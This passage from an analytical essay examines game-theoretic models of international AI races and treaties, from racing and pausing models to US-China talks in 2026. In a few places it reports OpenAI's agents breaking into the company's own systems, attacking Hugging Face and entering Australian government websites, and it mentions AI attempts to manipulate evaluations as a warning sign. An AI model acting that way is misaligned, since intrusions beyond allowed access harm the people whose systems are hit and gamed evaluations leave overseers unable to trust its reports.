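In the third game, restraint is each state's best choice, whatever the other does. As before, the first state to race causes an expected loss of 10, but the second adds 8.

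| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A 0, B 0 | A −16, B −4 |
| **A races** | A −4, B −16 | A −18, B −18 |

Even if B races, A would rather fall behind and lose 16 than join in and lose 18.

A state therefore compares the prize with the danger that its own racing would add. In the trust game, the first state to race adds enough danger to outweigh the prize, but the second does not. A catastrophe that can happen only once produces this pattern, as in the model of careless neighbours.

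The first two-state example was also a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither state gained from being ahead. So showing that AI policy is a prisoner's dilemma doesn't show whether states are racing.

A model can also easily produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own capability minus a rivalry factor times its rival's capability. A state then gains by racing, whatever its rival does. But the formula doesn't include disaster, so no level of danger could make a state hold back. If the factor is below 1, both states become more secure when both race, so there is no dilemma unless disaster is counted separately.

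Katzke and Futerman (2024) think governments are actually in a trust game. A government has reason to race if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that the same assumption makes racing extremely dangerous, because a race raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. If they are right, each government's main problem is to find out whether the other would also hold back.

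### Turning a lead into safety

Formal models can show how the capability gap affects this choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Safety levels run from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the probability that it avoids disaster.

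*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) assigns a payoff of 1 to a team that wins safely and 0 to every team if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0.4, a rival's safe victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The laggard can draw level only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then also what winning is worth to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

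*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster.

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Hostility 1 | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

In this model, a larger lead lowers the risk until it reaches zero, and halving the hostility between teams lowers it as much as doubling the lead. Without hostility, every team would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is that they can set a team back in the race. The model therefore includes racing but not free-riding.

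Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. For two fully hostile teams with capabilities between 0 and 0.9, the average risk is 55 percent when neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 70 percent when both teams know both capabilities, because teams that discover they are close cut safety sharply. With five teams, the risk is 82 percent without this knowledge and 85 percent with it.

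### Laggards that gamble

In that model the best score always wins, so a leader knows exactly how careful it can be and still win. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a state that is behind can still win by luck. Two states gradually learn about a new technology. At any point, a state can either wait or deploy the technology before fully understanding it. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it safely.

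The effect of a gap then depends on how hostile the laggard is and how far behind. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, doesn't deploy the technology until it has caught up, so catching up increases the danger. But a very hostile laggard that is not far behind will risk deploying a version it doesn't yet understand, because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up reduces the danger in this case, since the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. The world is often safest when the laggard has no real chance of winning.

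Stafford and colleagues also show that safety improvements can increase the danger. In one of their examples, hostility is fairly low and each use of the most powerful version of the technology a state can build carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20 percent, the states can settle on an equilibrium in which they use only more cautious versions, with a risk of 5 percent per attempt. If it is below about 17 percent, both always use the most powerful version. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent can therefore leave both states in more danger. This is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly. Once both states always use the most powerful version, further safety improvements help.

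Roussel and colleagues apply the idea of a gambling laggard to a moratorium on superintelligence. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of losing control, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely
- technological uncertainty, which makes the contest more of a lottery

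Each state either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe from its own AI, or races, which leaves a 15 percent risk if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a very bad outcome. That figure is a judgment, because the surveys didn't cover how much of the danger a pause would remove.

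Let *k* be the rival's chance of winning if both states race or both pause. When the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1), the paper's formulas imply that a state pauses if its rival does once the harm from losing control exceeds about 5.2*k* − 1, and pauses even if its rival races once the harm exceeds about 19.7*k* − 1.

When rivals are level, *k* is 0.5, so both have thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning. Its thresholds fall to −0.4 and 1.4, while the laggard's rise to 3.6 and 16.4.

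| Cost of losing control | Level rivals | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Trust game | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Trust game | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these four outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust, Subversion (the leader pauses and the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). Subversion is the most troubling for anyone who hopes a leader can set an example. At a cost of 2, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and has most to fear from its own AI. Its pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, so the laggard races. The world then faces a 15 percent risk in 38 percent of cases, or about 6 percent overall.

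That is still better than the 15 percent risk if both race, but worse than no risk if both pause. So whether the lead has made the world safer depends on whether evenly matched rivals would both have raced or both have paused. The laggard isn't free-riding on the leader's caution, because it wants to win and the leader's pause gives it a chance to do so.

The 15 percent strongly affects these results because it determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a state loses by pausing. If it were 5 percent, evenly matched rivals would play the trust game only at costs between about 2.9 and 5.2, and at a cost of 2 both would race. "Pause" is also misleading, because a state that pauses in the model can still win the race, and would do so with complete safety. A moratorium that left nobody with superintelligence would have no winner. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium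 may be closer to states' self-interest than critics assume. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

### Keeping pace with safety

A model with a single choice between pausing and racing leaves out how rivals respond when they can watch each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a contest in which each side can change its speed at any time. They wrote the paper during the debate over a 2026 proposal to pace frontier development. They model the players as profit-maximising firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The numbers below are invented, and time is in years.

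1. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing).
2. A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a speed of 0.5 whatever the firms do.
3. While neither firm is above the threshold, there is no danger. Once either is, disaster strikes at a rate of 0.12 a year, or about an 11 percent chance each year, and ends both firms' profits for good.
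4. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a rate of 0.3. If both advance together, profits grow at 0.2 per unit.
5. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year.

Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when firms advance exactly with the safety threshold. If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year and there is no danger. Each firm is then worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year, but the firms also face the disaster rate of 0.12. Each is then worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + 0.12), or about 4.5 times its current yearly profit. Racing adds 0.1 to the growth rate but 0.12 to the disaster rate, so both firms prefer pacing.

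Even so, racing can remain an equilibrium. If a firm's rival always races, the rival's AI is above the safety threshold and the danger exists whatever the firm does. The firm would lose ground by slowing to a safe pace without removing the danger, and its value would fall to about 2.1. It therefore does better by racing too, as in the trust game.

With these growth terms, greater danger encourages restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium at disaster rates below 0.1, and that pacing and racing are both equilibria between 0.1 and 0.25. Above 0.25, constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never stopped racing.

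Firms can also act too late. If both are already above the safety threshold, they would have to pause until safety catches up, and they would still face the danger during the pause. In the example, tied firms prefer to pause only if safety will catch up in less than about five and a half months. Otherwise, they race.

Hidden capability makes restraint harder because a firm can't respond to progress it doesn't see. Suppose each firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly starts racing builds up a lead during that time, and keeps it when the rival finds out and races too. Cheating is worth 4.9 with a six-month delay, less than the 5 from pacing, but 5.2 with a one-year delay. Pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds about eight months.

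This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing a rival's capability raises the risk. Their teams choose once and can only use the knowledge to compete, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to make their restraint depend on the rival's. The knowledge may therefore be valuable when someone can respond to cheating, but harmful otherwise.

In this model, neither firm can speed up safety research, so neither can free-ride on the other's efforts to do so. The firms also ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. A government that cared about its citizens' lives as well as its companies' profits would have more reason than the firms to pace AI development.

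### Racing despite shared ruin

A larger potential catastrophe encourages restraint in the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race is under way.

Two rivals are about to deploy an AI that could match or surpass people in every field. It has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, whoever deploys first gets its value of 50 and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose 200. Deployment costs 10.

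- The first to deploy expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10.
- The other expects −0.2 × 200 = −40.

Going first is better by 30, although it means an expected loss. If the harm from the catastrophe is 400 instead of 200, the two values fall to −50 and −80, and going first is still better by 30. The catastrophe harms both rivals equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls the range in which rivals deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it includes any AI worth between 12.5 and 62.5, and doubling the harm raises the upper end to 112.5.

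Fear can even speed up the race. If a state thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's AI only a 70 percent chance, it expects −60 from letting the rival go first. Its advantage from going first rises from 30 to 50, and the extra 20 would be larger if the feared catastrophe were worse. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival is also deterred.

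The arithmetic is right, but Tan assumes that somebody will deploy now. In terms of the three games, Tan considers only the column in which B races, and assumes that A's racing adds no danger. Any positive prize is then enough to make A race. Tan leaves out the possibility that both wait, which would make the AI safer in Tan's own model, because its chance of being safe rises with research time.

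*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. According to Tan, their model describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race in which the rival is already speeding up. The two results are compatible because a trust game has one equilibrium in which states cooperate and another in which they race. Tan shows how hard it is to leave the racing equilibrium, but not that states must end up there.

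The cancellation also applies only to harm that falls equally on both rivals. Accidents that hurt one rival more than the other can still be a deterrent. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems, OpenAI suffered losses that its competitors didn't, and it delayed a release.

### When a larger lead makes the world safer

| Model | Does a larger lead make the world safer? | Main reason |
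|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes | The best score always wins, so the leader can spend its lead on safety |
| Stafford and colleagues | Not if the laggard is hostile and still has a chance | A laggard can win from behind |
| Roussel and colleagues | It depends on the cost of losing control | The leader becomes more cautious and the laggard less |
| Fudenberg and Koh | It depends on how far the leader is above the safety threshold | A leader that pauses lets its rival catch up |
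| Tan | Not considered | The rivals are equal |

The clearest disagreement is over a laggard's chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard can win only by cutting safety enough to overtake the leader, and the leader can make that unattractive. In the models of Stafford and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, luck can decide the race, so a laggard that expects to lose has a reason to gamble. Real technology races surely involve luck, which makes the conditional answer more believable than a plain yes.

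A lead also gives a state time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has less to copy as it draws closer. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. A leader with a large advantage in computing can therefore pause alone for a while, but near-equals have little time to react if one of them cheats.

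Holding back alone can still be harmful. Gan finds that some rules make the leader's own AI safer but raise the global risk of catastrophe. These rules slow the leader when AI is already very capable, so a follower that keeps racing can catch up. This result depends partly on Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the follower were more careful than the leader, losing the lead to it would matter much less.

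The value of winning affects every answer. Armstrong et al. and Stafford et al. assume that a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster. If a government would rather risk everyone's ruin than live under its rival, that assumption fails, and the leader's lead would protect the world less than the first table of disaster risks suggests. In Tan's model the winner takes all, which is one reason the race is so hard to stop. If the loser also gets much of the benefit, for instance through cheap access to the winner's AI, states gain less by winning and have less reason to gamble.

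Most of these models have only two players. When Armstrong and colleagues add more teams and everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger grows, because how cautious the leader is depends on its lead over the closest rival. A leader far ahead of one country but only slightly ahead of another would be in a tight race. All the models leave out states that can't win but would suffer from a disaster, as most countries would.

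It is hard to place the United States and China in any of these models. The United States has an enormous lead in computing power, but its published AI models are only a few months ahead. If computing power decides the outcome, China may be far enough behind to see little point in gambling. If the quality of AI models decides it, the two countries are close, and the trust game fits best. Stafford and colleagues describe a danger between these two cases, when a hostile laggard is still capable enough to hope to win.

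Beliefs about the danger may matter as much as the capability gap, though most of these models assume that both sides share them. Suppose, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, that two states are equally capable, but one government puts the harm from losing control at 10 and the other at 1. The first then pauses and the second races, whatever the other does. The result is the same as in Subversion, but without a capability gap. A state that holds back may therefore face a rival that races because it sees less danger, rather than because it is free-riding or desperate to catch up.

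## What could make states contribute

Premise 5 of the free-rider argument is that no authority can make states pay for safety. This is true, since no court or world government can order the United States or China to spend money on it. But the argument also depends on nothing else leading them to pay. States have given up profitable chemicals, weapons and seal hunting under voluntary treaties, because those treaties changed what each state gained by taking part.

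### Treaties that enforce themselves

A state can refuse to sign a treaty and can usually withdraw from one it has signed. A treaty therefore lasts only if every member gains from both joining and complying. Barrett called such treaties self-enforcing in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and showed that they may achieve little.

Suppose there are ten equal states. Each state's precautions cost it $10 billion a year and prevent $4 billion of damage a year in every state, including itself. No state acts alone, because it would lose $6 billion a year. If all ten act, each gains $30 billion a year.

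In Barrett's model, the members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group. In this example, each state's precautions cost it 10 and are worth 4 to every state, including itself. With three members, each one's precautions are worth 12 to the group, so all three take them and each gains 2. If one member left, the other two would also stop taking precautions, because these would be worth only 8 to the two of them. The member that left would gain nothing, so all three stay. With four members, each gains 6, but a member that leaves gains 12, because the other three keep taking precautions. The treaty therefore shrinks to three.

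| Cost of each state's precautions | Members that stay | World's gain from the treaty | World's gain if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3 | $90 billion | $300 billion |
| $18 billion | 5 | $110 billion | $220 billion |
| $30 billion | 8 | $80 billion | $100 billion |

The most states join a treaty when there is least to gain from joining. A treaty with many members may therefore require little that they wouldn't have done anyway.

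The result is bleak because members can punish a state for leaving only by dropping their own precautions, and they do so only when it is in their interest. Negotiators have found several ways to give states better reasons to stay.

### Changing what states gain by joining

A treaty can require a minimum number of members before it takes effect. If the ten-state treaty needed all ten, a state that refused to sign would block it and lose its gain of 30. But the other nine would still gain 26 each by going ahead without that state, so it can expect them to change the rule.

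The minimum participation clause works better when acting without the others is pointless. In the earlier example of careless neighbours, a state lost 18 if both were careful, 36 if both were careless and 38 if it alone was careful. Neither state wants to be careful alone, and a treaty that binds neither until both have signed removes that danger. The clause therefore suits weakest-link goods and trust games, in which states hold back because they fear acting alone.

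The best-known use of trade measures is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It could take effect only once it had been joined by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Members could not trade the chemicals, or products that contained them, such as refrigerators, with non-members. A country that stayed out therefore lost customers and suppliers, and companies gained little by moving their factories there. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

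The Protocol also faced an easier free-rider problem. The American government estimated that acting would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion over many decades, even if no other country acted. In the notation of the two-state example, *h* was far greater than *c* for the United States, the largest producer, so it had no reason to free-ride. The trade measures mattered for countries with less at stake.

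In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a broader penalty, in which club members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content. In a model of 15 world regions, voluntary agreements without a penalty collapsed. Modest tariffs persuaded most regions to join when the carbon price was low, but getting them to accept a high price was much harder.

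The ten-state example shows how such a club can grow. Suppose each of the three members imposes a tariff that costs every outsider $2.5 billion a year. A fourth state would then lose $7.5 billion by staying out but only $6 billion by joining, because its precautions cost $10 billion and prevent $4 billion of damage at home. Once it joins, the fifth state faces four tariffs, and soon all ten states are members. A club needs a minimum size for its penalties to work. With only two members, the tariffs would cost an outsider $5 billion, which is less than the cost of joining, so no state would join to avoid them.

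Trade penalties suit total-effort goods and mutual restraint if the holdouts need the members' markets. They work badly against a state that trades with nobody, which is a serious problem if that state is the weakest link. Members must also be willing to pay more for imports.

Payments can persuade a state to contribute when a penalty would not. In the earlier example, the source state stopped at three safety measures. Going on to ten would have cost it $24.5 billion and saved other states $49 billion. If the others pay it $30 billion to do so, it gains $5.5 billion and they gain $19 billion. A 1911 treaty used this principle to protect fur seals in the North Pacific. The United States and Russia, which controlled most of the breeding islands, gave Japan and Canada a share of the skins, and those countries stopped hunting seals at sea.

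Receiving states still have to agree on who pays, and each would prefer that the others did. A source state may also exaggerate the danger from its industry, or choose not to reduce it, hoping for a larger payment. These problems are smallest when a weakest-link country wants to help but lacks the means. For example, paying for DNA screening in a poor country wouldn't tempt its government to create a danger. Payment is least promising for a racing state, because it has to exceed what the state thinks victory is worth.

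What a state offers in exchange for safety commitments matters too. If the United States offered China advanced chips, it would also strengthen its rival's AI industry. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, The Next Web reported. That is up to about 750,000 chips, more than the middle estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. The summit ended without a signed agreement on AI governance, so the United States had offered something China wanted without getting a safety commitment in return, although none of the chips had shipped by then.

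### Cooperation when nobody knows the threshold

Fear of a catastrophe might persuade states to cooperate without tariffs or payments. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* by having 400 people play a game for real money in groups of ten.

1. Each player had €20 in a fund and 20 chips. Ten of the chips were worth 10 cents each to the player, and the other ten €1 each.
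2. Players could keep their chips or give them to a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each of the ten players 5 cents.
3. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.
4. Before giving, players could propose a target and announce what they would contribute, but nothing bound them to it.

If every player gives 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, each spends €6, gets €7.50 back from the pool and avoids the €15 loss. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but causes the catastrophe. Because no player gains by holding back alone, the threat of catastrophe turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

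In other groups, the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, so one more chip lowered the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the player who gave the chip, and the pool returned another 5 cents. The players therefore faced a prisoner's dilemma again, because an expensive chip cost its owner €1 and returned only 20 cents, although it was worth €2 to the group.

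When the players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. When they didn't, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely in the other four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tried narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points*. If the threshold can lie anywhere in a range of *w* chips, an expensive chip pays for the player who gives it when

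15/*w* + 0.05 > 1, which means that *w* is less than about 16

The chip is worth €1.55 to its owner when the range is 145 to 155, but only €0.80 when it is 140 to 160. Groups often avoided the catastrophe with the narrower range and nearly always failed to with the wider one.

For AI, the range of uncertainty is very wide. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its developers lose control of it, or whether such a threshold exists. Researchers don't agree on what to measure. The experiments also suggest that modest scientific progress may not help cooperation much. Halving the original range from 100 chips to 50 raises the value of an expensive chip from 20 to 35 cents, still much less than its cost.

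Cooperation looks more likely on AI than in the experiment, for two reasons. If the catastrophe had cost each player €100 instead of €15, then once the group had given 100 chips, an expensive chip would have been worth €1.05 even with the wide range. A government that thinks loss of control would be ruinous may therefore hold back although it doesn't know where the danger begins. The players also gave only once, while two governments can watch each other for years and respond.

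Other differences make cooperation on AI harder than in the experiment. No player wanted the others to fall behind, as rival states might. The players' contributions were also pooled, so a generous player could make up for a mean one, whereas one reckless developer could cross the threshold for AI however careful the others were. On balance, the experiments give good reason to doubt that fear alone will produce an agreement, though we can't infer from them how two governments would act with far more at stake.

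Negotiators can set a limit themselves, such as a cap on computing power or a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities, so that states know where to stop. But an AI system slightly above the limit may be no more dangerous than one slightly below it, so a state that crosses it may face no consequences except those other states impose. A negotiated limit therefore needs inspection and penalties in a way that a known natural threshold does not.

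### Three proposals for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a club that makes market access depend on certification. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact between rivals who expect each other to cheat. Under a third proposal, states would observe a moratorium on superintelligence because they feared the consequences of breaking it.

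| Proposal | Who must join | How to check compliance | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The largest markets and the countries that supply AI chips | An international body audits each country's rules and enforcement | They lose chips and customers |
| Pact without trust | The United States and China | Agreed warning signs and independent evaluators | They gain safety without holding back, until they can build such systems |
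| Moratorium | Every state able to build superintelligence | Tracking of chips and large data centers | Nothing, while they lack the ability |

Under the certification plan, an international organisation would certify countries, not individual companies. A country would pass if its rules for civilian AI met a common standard and it enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting chips and other inputs to those countries. The plan borrows from civil aviation, where international auditors check how well each country supervises its airlines.

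This resembles the Montreal Protocol, and it could work well on a country that wants to build AI with imported chips. It would have less effect on China because American export controls already deny Chinese companies the most advanced chips, so a club could only threaten to withhold the rest. Import bans are also harder to apply to AI than to refrigerators. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a pump with an uncertified model, and a free model downloaded from the internet never passes through customs.

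The audits would depend on what each country's regulator can see. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. If a well-funded national institute can't insist on access, foreign auditors who rely on such institutes won't learn much either. Countries would have to change their own laws before certification meant anything.

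Wagman is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and led a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. She thinks Washington and Beijing won't agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but that neither gains from losing control of its AI systems. She therefore proposes that both agree in advance to slow or pause specified steps in development if warning signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. These signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more skilful attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual increases in computing use.

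Because the threshold is unknown, the pact would have states act well before anyone expects to reach it. Cheating remains a problem. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that states are better off complying.

The earlier example of a racing state shows what "sufficiently" means. Each state lost 3 a year if both took precautions and 8 if neither did, while a state that skipped them alone gained 2. Cheating in secret therefore leaves a state 5 a year better off than keeping the pact. Once the other state notices, it has reason to race too, because it would lose 13 a year as the only careful state but 8 if both raced. The cheater is then 5 a year worse off than under the pact. Over ten years, a state caught after two gains 10 and then loses 40, while one caught after six gains 30 and then loses 20.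 If states value future years as much as present ones, cheating benefits them only when it stays hidden for more than half the period. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that restraint breaks down once a rival's progress stays hidden too long.

A pact between two rivals may need no outside enforcer if each can quickly find out when the other breaks it, but it is doubtful that they could. In the Chatham House research paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Inspectors could count chips or measure a data center's power use without seeing any weights, but these checks would reveal a large training run more easily than a new method that needed less computing power.

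A moratorium depends least on other countries' goodwill. If a government fears losing control of superintelligence more than it values building it first, it will stop whether or not anyone threatens it, as in some of Roussel and colleagues' cases. It could also enforce the ban at home. The US government, at least, clearly has the power to stop a frontier company. In June 2026, its action took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

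A moratorium does not change the payoffs for a government that sees little danger. The other two proposals at least try to, through tariffs or the threat of a renewed race. A moratorium written for two countries would also soon need more members.

De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, expect no single kind of solution to be enough and recommend a mix of regulation, markets and self-organisation. No world government exists to regulate countries, so a treaty is a form of self-organisation, and each member then has to regulate its own companies. Markets help if customers or insurers reward safer products, but neither has a reason to consider damage to strangers abroad. De Neufville and Baum also stress that much depends on whether developers are open about their technology, and this applies to all three proposals.

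### What governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first leaders' summit of the year in Beijing in May. According to Brookings (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue between the governments. But when the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, only China had formally announced the dialogue, and it had given no date.

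The subject became more urgent in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "pacing the frontier". He cited the growing role of AI in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Wagman describes the plan as having three levels: action inside the leading companies, agreements among companies and governments, and finally a global arrangement that includes China.

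Amodei also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argued that the warning deserved attention but should not become a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

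Beijing's reaction is understandable in terms of clubs. A penalty gives a state a reason to join only if joining ends the penalty. Chip restrictions meant to keep China behind regardless of what it does about safety give it no such reason. They may still make the world safer by preserving a lead large enough for the leading state to be cautious, but that argument is unlikely to persuade China.

Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left chip export controls out of the talks. Leaving them out made agreement easier but removed the strongest inducement either side had.

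The summit produced the alert channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, but no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that neither side had explained which incidents would count or what it would have to report.

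Bessent said on November 10 that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue at their next meeting, in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later it was still not public who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

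An alert channel can be a self-enforcing agreement. It costs almost nothing, and if a state's AI agents accidentally break into a rival's networks, the state has good reason to say so before the rival treats the break-in as an attack. Bessent said the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a state has much less reason to report an accident that the other hasn't noticed, especially if the report would reveal a new ability. The channel also does nothing for third countries. Australia, for example, would not have learned any sooner that OpenAI's models had entered its government's websites.

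Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. At their September meeting, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Xi said AI must develop under human control, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The United States, the leading source state, therefore currently rejects the domestic rules that the certification plan depends on. Xi's statement doesn't show that China would hold back if the United States did.

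In October, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would cover some models that companies deploy overseas, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. In principle, such controls could stop a dangerous model from leaving China. But they don't apply to access through websites and apps or to technology that is already public, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. So the main routes by which Chinese models reach other countries would stay largely open. The draft seems meant more to protect an industry than to contribute to other countries' safety.

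Other countries have tried both small groups and large ones. According to Capacity, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued privately at the G7 summit in June for an American-led coalition to set global rules, and Amodei wanted trade in chips to exclude China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States and eight partners agreed in November to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. The accord shows that governments can form an AI club quickly when they want to. But its purpose is security of supply, and no reported terms tie membership to how safely a country builds AI.

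The United Nations sought broad participation, bringing together 170 countries in Geneva in July for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where a new scientific panel presented its first assessment. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) call for independent tests before release, judged against agreed thresholds. They also propose a formal route for the panel's evidence into the negotiations before the next dialogue in May, and a fund to help poorer countries take part. Barrett's model would predict that 170 countries agree on very little that requires sacrifice from them. The panel may prove more useful than the dialogue, since the threshold experiments suggest that cooperation depends on shared knowledge of where the danger lies.

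The G20 includes both leading AI states, the European Union and most large economies, which together control most of the markets and supplies a club would need. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September 2026 all its members backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new ones, though they still differed on oversight and safety. The members agreed easily because the text required little of them.

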